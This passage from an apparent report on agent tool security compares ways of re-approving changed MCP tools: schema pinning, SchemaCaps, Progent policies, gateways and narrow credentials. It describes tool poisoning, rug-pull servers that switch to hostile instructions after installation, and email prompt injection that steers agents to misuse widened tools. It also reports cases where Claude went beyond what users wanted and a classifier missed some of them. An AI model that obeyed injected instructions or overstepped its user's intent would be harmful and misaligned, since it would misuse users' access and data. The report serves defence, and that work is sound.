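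An argument can be less dangerous than its schema suggests. One of the confirmed cases is `regionUrl`, a web address that the error-monitoring service Sentry added to its tools. The schema may accept any text, but Sentry's *Security* says that the server rejects addresses outside a short list of approved hosts. SchemaCaps would ask about `regionUrl` anyway, because it has no access to checks in the server's code. That seems the right choice, since the vendor could remove those checks without changing the schema.

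### How many questions each rule asks

The researchers counted how often each rule would have asked someone to approve a change during the pilot:

| Rule | Questions about existing tools | Total with 907 added tools |
|---|---|---|
| Pin the whole definition | 2,004 | 2,911 |
| Pin the input schema | 1,197 | 2,104 |
| SchemaCaps, treating every argument as important | 645 | 1,552 |
| Ask unless the change is backward compatible | 617 | 1,524 |

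SchemaCaps triggers only 28 more questions than the compatibility rule, but the two rules have only about 220 questions in common. The compatibility rule triggers questions about 394 changes that SchemaCaps lets through, most of which broke old calls without adding power. SchemaCaps triggers questions about 421 changes that the compatibility rule lets through, including all 412 compatible widenings. The compatibility rule therefore requires nearly as much attention as SchemaCaps, but mostly for the wrong changes.

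The comparison with a full pin overstates the advantage of SchemaCaps. With a full pin, a client would have asked 2,004 questions, 807 of them about changes to only a title or description. Most of these changes are probably harmless, but in tool poisoning an attacker hides instructions in the description. A client that used SchemaCaps for schemas and still pinned descriptions would have asked at least 1,452 questions. SchemaCaps needs 46 percent fewer questions than a schema pin, which also ignores the tool's description.

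Under every rule, the client asks about all 907 added tools, because each one gives the agent something new. These tools account for 58 percent of the approval requests under SchemaCaps, so better comparison of existing tools can eliminate at most the other 42 percent. In the tracker example, `delete_issue` and `share_file` would each need approval under any of these rules.

A client could cut its questions about existing tools to 413 by relying on the program that looks for suspicious names. But this program was wrong about a quarter of the arguments it flagged and missed at least two-fifths of those that mattered. In a staged test, a deployment tool that could only deploy to a test environment began to accept other environments. The program let the change through because the argument's name, `env`, matched none of its patterns.

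That test was one of several in which an email told the agent to misuse a changed tool. In its default mode, SchemaCaps blocked every attack that relied on a wider schema, while the compatibility rule let all of them through. The agent was a script that always obeyed the email, so the tests can show whether a client refuses a call, but not how often a real model would attempt one.

### Changes outside the schema

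SchemaCaps does not protect against hidden behaviour changes, and can be weaker than a full pin. If a vendor changes what a tool does and rewords its description in the same release, a full pin at least prompts someone to look, while SchemaCaps lets the update through.

*ToolContractGate* (2026), a design that checks each call against a stored contract, has the same limit. It can detect when a tool's declared side effects become more serious, but a call can pass if the tool is still declared read-only after its server begins to write records. The underlying problem, as Pelov (2026) explains in *Bounded Capabilities for Agent Tool Interfaces*, is that the vendor both writes the schema and vouches that the tool follows it. A client that compares two schemas therefore sees only changes the vendor has declared.

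### Progent

A client can also limit what the agent may do with its tools, even if the tools accept more. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a policy that lists the tools it may call and the argument values it may use, and blocks any call the policy doesn't allow.

A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. For each proposed policy *P′*, an SMT solver, the kind of program AWS uses to compare cloud policies, checks whether *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*). If so, the new policy allows no new calls, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change needs approval, so the agent's set of allowed calls can't grow without it. The researchers call this guarantee "monotonic confinement."

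In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email.

| What the agent reads | Proposed change to the policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's email, which asks for a summary of recent emails on Slack | Allow reading emails, looking up the user's Slack details and posting to Slack | Needs approval |
| The user's Slack name, `alice` | Allow posts only to `alice` | Applied automatically |
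| An email with a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger | Allow sending emails, if the instruction fools the model | Needs approval |

The solver can't distinguish Alice's request from the stranger's, since both arrive by email and both need new permissions. Someone has to tell them apart, or the company can have Progent refuse every expansion. In tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, only 6 percent of policy updates were expansions.

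Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. For this result, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user, so the improvement came from the policies that the language model wrote, not from the approval step. The first policy, with no updates, reduced the rate to 2.5 percent. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded.

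Progent narrows an agent's powers within a task, but those powers can change between tasks. The language model writes a new policy for each request based on the tools available at the time, and in most configurations nobody reviews that first policy. If the tracker's vendor adds `delete_issue` on Tuesday, a request on Wednesday to tidy up duplicate issues could start with a policy that already allows deletion. The guarantee would still hold, because the policy hasn't grown since the task began.

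A company can also set fixed rules that apply to every task. Each rule applies to a particular tool, so the company can't forbid `delete_issue` until it knows that the tool exists. As defined, a rule also restricts only the arguments it mentions. A rule that allows `search_issues` for certain queries might therefore allow the same search with a `deliver_to` argument added, even though nobody has edited the policy.

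Before Progent writes its next policy, SchemaCaps could hold back the new tool and, if the old schema was closed, the new argument. Progent could then limit what each task may do with the tools someone has approved. Neither team tested the two together.

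## Who should review tool changes, and does review work?

A rule such as SchemaCaps can determine which changes need approval, but a person still has to approve or reject them. Tests of the coding agent Claude Code suggest that users do this poorly when prompted. An administrator who compares the old and new definitions once for the whole company would probably do better, though nobody has measured how many bad changes such reviews catch. A company can also restrict what the agent's account can do, so that a missed change does less damage.

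### How many questions to expect

The pilot by Ameur and colleagues covered 39 servers over 21 months. Its totals, including added tools, were 2,911 questions for a full pin and 1,552 for SchemaCaps, so the averages per server per month are

2,911 / (39 × 21) = 3.6 and 1,552 / (39 × 21) = 1.9

A company with ten servers would get about 36 questions a month with a full pin, or 19 with SchemaCaps. At five minutes per question, one administrator could answer them in three hours or about an hour and a half, respectively. But if 50 employees each answered the questions for their own agent, they would get about 950 a month in total, even with SchemaCaps.

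These averages are rough because a few servers caused most of the review work. Third-party servers accounted for 1,895 of the 2,004 questions about existing tools under a full pin, and MCP's official examples for 109. A company that mostly uses third-party servers should expect more questions than the average. The researchers also sampled at most 20 releases of each server, out of 1,856 releases in all. Skipping releases can merge several changes into one, so the true review load for a frequently updated server is probably higher.

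On the other hand, many questions arrive together and need only one decision. When one vendor added the same two file-path arguments to 37 tools, a reviewer could have judged all 37 changes at once. Ameur and colleagues still worry that people would approve the questions without reading them, even the 645 that SchemaCaps generated about existing tools.

### Users at a prompt

People approve nearly everything Claude Code asks them about. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that people accepted 93 percent of prompts and described "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. By August 2026, the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

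Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Anthropic's automated classifier, which auto mode uses in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent).

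Refusals fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This supports the idea that users tire of reviewing prompts, but even the early rate was very low. Asking fewer questions would therefore have a limited effect, and a company that switched from a full pin to SchemaCaps shouldn't expect its users to become careful reviewers.

The testers had little to lose in an artificial environment, and people may take more care with their own code. Anthropic also published the results to justify making auto mode the default. The experiment tested shell commands, and questions about new tools might get more attention because they come up less often. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests, so they don't approve everything by reflex. But they probably reject some plans because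 they prefer another approach, not because they're worried about safety.

If the 13.6 percent did carry over to tool changes, and 50 employees each got a prompt about a dangerous new tool, about seven would refuse it and 43 would accept. Each refusal would protect only that person's agent, unless they told someone who could block the tool for everyone.

Approval prompts also often cover more than the user realises. In *Copilot Studio*, Gomez (2026) examined a Microsoft server that lets an agent manage other agents. Four of its five main tools take an `action` argument, with 51 possible values between them. Depending on that argument, `manage_agents` can list a company's agents or permanently delete one. Many clients remember approvals by tool name, so a user who approves the tool once to see a list may also have approved deletion.

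Gomez considers the design reasonable, because 51 separate tools would take up a lot of the model's context. The server also supplies a clear warning that deletion is permanent, but only if the client requests the details of that action. If Microsoft added a 52nd action, a client that approves tools by name would treat it as approved too.

### A classifier in place of the user

In auto mode, a classifier checks each action shortly before the agent takes it. According to Anthropic, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output, so neither can mislead it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" in a code repository, and the agent tries to delete branches from the shared copy. The classifier should block this because the request was vague and the deletion can't be undone. "Tidy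 up the duplicate issues" is a similar request, so the classifier might well stop the agent from using `delete_issue`.

The classifier might also fail. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as consent. A request to tidy up could easily cause that mistake.

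Companies can add their own categories of forbidden action to auto mode. They could presumably ban deletions in the tracker before a deletion tool exists, which a rule attached to a tool's name can't do. But a classifier that reads only tool calls would have approved the emails sent through postmark-mcp, because the extra recipient never appeared in a call.

### Reviewing once for everyone

A company can review a change before it reaches any user's agent. Each place where it might do this gives the reviewer different information:

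| Place of review | What the reviewer can check | What gets past |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | One call, its arguments and the task behind it | Later calls, if the client remembers approvals by name |
| Administrator's comparison | The old and new definitions | Hidden behaviour changes |
| Test before a release | All the application's tools together | Changes to remote servers between releases |
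| Gateway | Every tool list and call that passes through it | Direct connections; widened arguments, if it matches only names |
| Vendor or registry | Each update, once for all customers | Whether a particular customer wants the new power |

An administrator knows things about the company that a program can't learn from a tool's definition, such as whether anyone needs the company's agents to delete issues. The administrator's decision also covers every user, though a careless approval exposes them all. Administrators need to see exactly what changed, as ChatGPT's do for custom servers. Agent 365, Microsoft's system for managing agents, has a page that lists each server's name, status, type and publisher. Administrators can block or unblock a server there, but Microsoft doesn't describe a way to compare the server's tools before and after a change.

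Review can also miss tool changes if only an update to the agent triggers it. According to Microsoft's *Submit agent to the Agent Store from Agent Builder*, each update to an agent needs a new submission, which an administrator reviews before release. This works well when the agent's maker changes the agent. But if the agent fetches its tools live, the tracker's vendor can add `delete_issue` without anyone updating the agent, so nothing is submitted for review.

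In December 2026, Microsoft announced that federated Copilot connectors, which link its assistant to other companies' services, could now write, update and delete data as well as read it. KBY Technologies' *Copilot Federated Connectors Write and Delete Data* advised administrators to open each connector and check what it may do. An administrator with 30 connectors would have to do this 30 times, and might not read the announcement before users tried the new actions.

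A test before a release, like the one in mcp-warden, can spare people some of this reading. It can also check the tools as a set, for example by testing whether the agent has just gained its first way to send data out. Whether the test stops a release depends on its settings. In an example from LangSight's *MCP Server Security*, a scanner rates changes to three tools as a medium problem. The automated scan fails on critical problems, so these changes alone would apparently not stop the release.

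### Gateways and vendor screening

A company can route the traffic between its agents and their tool servers through a program called a gateway. If the gateway passes on only the tools on an approved list, a new tool such as `delete_issue` stays hidden from every agent in the company until someone adds it to the list. The gateway enforces the list, but a person or a rule still has to decide which tools belong on it.

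In *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, Dhamsania (2026) recommends a gateway for any company with more than a handful of servers. Checks on individual servers depend on each server's developer, while a gateway can apply the same rules to every server, record their tool definitions and raise an alert when one changes. Dhamsania overstates the NSA's support in writing that it and Microsoft independently reached this conclusion. The NSA suggests ordinary proxies as one way to add controls, but warns that proxies designed for MCP are limited, still maturing and best used with caution.

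Some policies that appear to be enforced centrally also work only if the server applies them. Microsoft explains on its Copilot Studio blog that administrators can use data policies to reliably block a whole MCP server. A few servers, such as the one for Outlook Mail, also apply limits on individual tools, but the platform doesn't enforce those limits. An administrator who used such a policy to block only `delete_issue` would have to test whether the tracker's server applied it.

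A vendor that screens updates for all its customers can afford better tools and more specialised staff than most of them can. It can catch a poisoned description before any customer's agent reads it. But the vendor doesn't know what each customer meant to approve. Microsoft's run-time classifiers, for example, could allow an accurately described deletion tool that a customer never wanted. The official MCP registry can't catch poisoned descriptions because it has no tool definitions to screen.

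### Which servers to recheck

A company short of time might recheck only the servers that have changed most in the past. Bharti tested this on the official registry by ranking servers on their earlier changes and picking the top 5 percent. Rechecking only that group would have missed about 80 percent of the known servers whose descriptions later changed, though it would have caught about four times as many as rechecking a random 5 percent.

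Past changes do help predict later ones. In the older part of the registry, servers that had changed their description in the first half of the study had a 13.8 percent chance of changing it again in the second half, compared with 2.8 percent for the rest. The trouble is that few servers had any such history. If 50 servers in 1,000 have changed before, these rates give

50 × 0.138 ≈ 7 changes among them, and 950 × 0.028 ≈ 27 among the others

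The 50 servers most likely to change then account for about a fifth of the changes, close to what Bharti measured. Checking more servers helps little, because the rest have no history to rank them by.

If we include servers that joined the registry later, about half of all those that changed, the ranking does even worse and catches only about 10 percent. This matters less to a company with a fixed set of approved servers, since it should review a new server when adding it anyway.

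Bharti recommends checking a description whenever its digest changes and regularly sweeping the whole registry. For about 19,000 servers, this would mean checking about 39 changed descriptions a day, plus 2,700 checks a day for a weekly sweep or 630 for a monthly one. At the same rates, a company with 100 servers would check about six changed descriptions a month, and a weekly sweep would add 14 checks a day.

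These workloads apply to the registry's own descriptions, which have at most 100 characters, and not to live tools. But the same reasoning applies to live tools. A client already receives the tool definitions, and a program can compare their digests almost instantly, so a company doesn't need to guess which servers will change. People then need to review only the differences.

Checking the tool list every time the client fetches it also catches changes sooner than periodic sweeps do. The NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server showed harmless instructions at installation and switched to hostile ones after its second use. A monthly sweep might not have found the switch for weeks, but a digest that covered the description would have changed the next time the client fetched the list. Sweeps are still useful for finding changes that digests miss, such as a hidden change in behaviour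 that only repeating a test call would reveal.

### Limiting the credential

Whoever does the reviewing will sometimes approve the wrong change or miss one altogether. A narrow credential limits the damage because the service behind the tool refuses requests that the credential doesn't cover. Let *T* be the actions that the server's tools make possible, *L* the actions that the client lets the agent request, and *R* the actions that its credential permits. The agent can then do only

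*E* = *T* ∩ *L* ∩ *R*

When a vendor adds a tool, *T* grows. If the client allows new tools by default, *L* grows with it, and *R* is the only limit left. In the tracker example, *R* already included deletion. A read-only credential would have stopped `delete_issue`, but perhaps not `share_file`, because some services treat sharing a file as reading it.

Gomez (2026) described a conference demonstration that shows how easily people mistake *L* for *R*. The post, headed *Copilot Studio*, appeared a week before the one on the 51 actions. In the demonstration, three agents shared one custom server with eight tools. The sales agent had access to four of them, and the finance and inventory agents had access to two each. Copilot Studio enforced these limits, so a prompt injection couldn't make the finance agent call `get_inventory`.

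Gomez then looked for the matching check in the server's code and found none. The server didn't require a password, key or any other proof of identity, and Copilot Studio had no credential to send it. While the server was online, anyone with its web address could have used all eight tools. Gomez blames the setup rather than Copilot Studio, which worked as Microsoft documents, and suggests asking who enforces any such limit "when the caller is not the agent".

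This was one person's demonstration, and Gomez reports no misuse. The server's tools didn't change during it, but the same weakness would matter after an update. If the server gained a ninth tool, Copilot Studio could block all three agents from using it, but every other program that could reach the server could still use it.

Gomez suggests moving the limit to the server by using Microsoft's SQL MCP Server, which gives agents access to a database. The server can set permissions for each role on individual tables and fields, and these apply to every tool automatically, so a new tool would start with no more access to the data than the old ones had. Gomez had not yet rebuilt the demonstration this way. The server's standard tools are very general, so without those permissions an agent allowed to use `read_records` could read everything the company had exposed.

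Agents often work through a user's own account, which usually has far more access than their task requires. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack scenario in which an approved tool becomes malicious and an analyst's agent sends it a summary of invoices. The agent queries the database with the analyst's permissions, the outside server is on the approved list, and by default there may be no alert. A separate credential for the agent, covering only the records it needs, would have reduced the amount of data that could be stolen. Microsoft's *Activate Approved MCP Servers and Manage Tool Access* explains how administrators can give each agent its own permissions, and rates the effort as medium.

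Dhamsania reports that Microsoft also issues short-lived credentials with minimal permissions for its internal servers. The short lifetime mainly helps if someone steals a credential. A new tool can still use whatever the credential allows until it expires, so the minimal permissions matter more here. Microsoft's account of these practices also lists monitoring for data that leaves in ways that don't fit a tool's declared purpose, which could expose misuse that the credential permits.

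Credentials also have limits as a safeguard. A service may offer only broad permissions, and an agent that needs to delete some issues must have a credential that can delete. A credential that starts out narrow can also gain permissions over time.

### Official guidance

The NSA warns more directly than most other guidance that a trusted server can often gain capabilities or access to data without anyone's approval. Yet none of its nine groups of recommendations includes approving a tool again after it changes. The closest recommendation is to treat dynamic tool discovery with caution unless the client can verify where a tool came from or check that its use is authorised. Only the authorisation check would help with the tracker, because `delete_issue` did come from the vendor.

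The NSA also recommends an inventory of agents and tools with their versions, and regular network scans that report differences. A reviewer could compare a new tool list with the inventory. The scans, as the NSA describes them, look for new or altered services on the network, so they would find an unauthorised server but might miss a new tool on an approved one.

OWASP's list of the ten main MCP risks, still in beta, has separate entries for scope creep, tool poisoning and software supply chain attacks. LatticeFlow AI, which has turned the list into a set of controls, recommends reviewing permissions at regular intervals and after every change, with a documented reason and approval for any increase. It classifies rug pulls as tool poisoning, for which it recommends signed schemas.

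These controls come closest to requiring re-approval, but their effect depends largely on what a company counts as a permission. The tracker's update didn't change the team member's account, so a review of account permissions alone would find no increase. To catch the change, the company would have to count the tools themselves, and preferably their arguments, as part of the agent's permissions. Signed schemas wouldn't solve this, since the tracker's vendor could sign both new tools.

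The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, wrote a white paper on MCP security with help from Anthropic and the protocol's maintainers. CoSAI (2026) covers supply chains, identity and access, and safe deployment, and recommends changes to the protocol. If MCP itself required clients to hold back changed tools, small teams would be protected without building a gateway or following NSA guidance.
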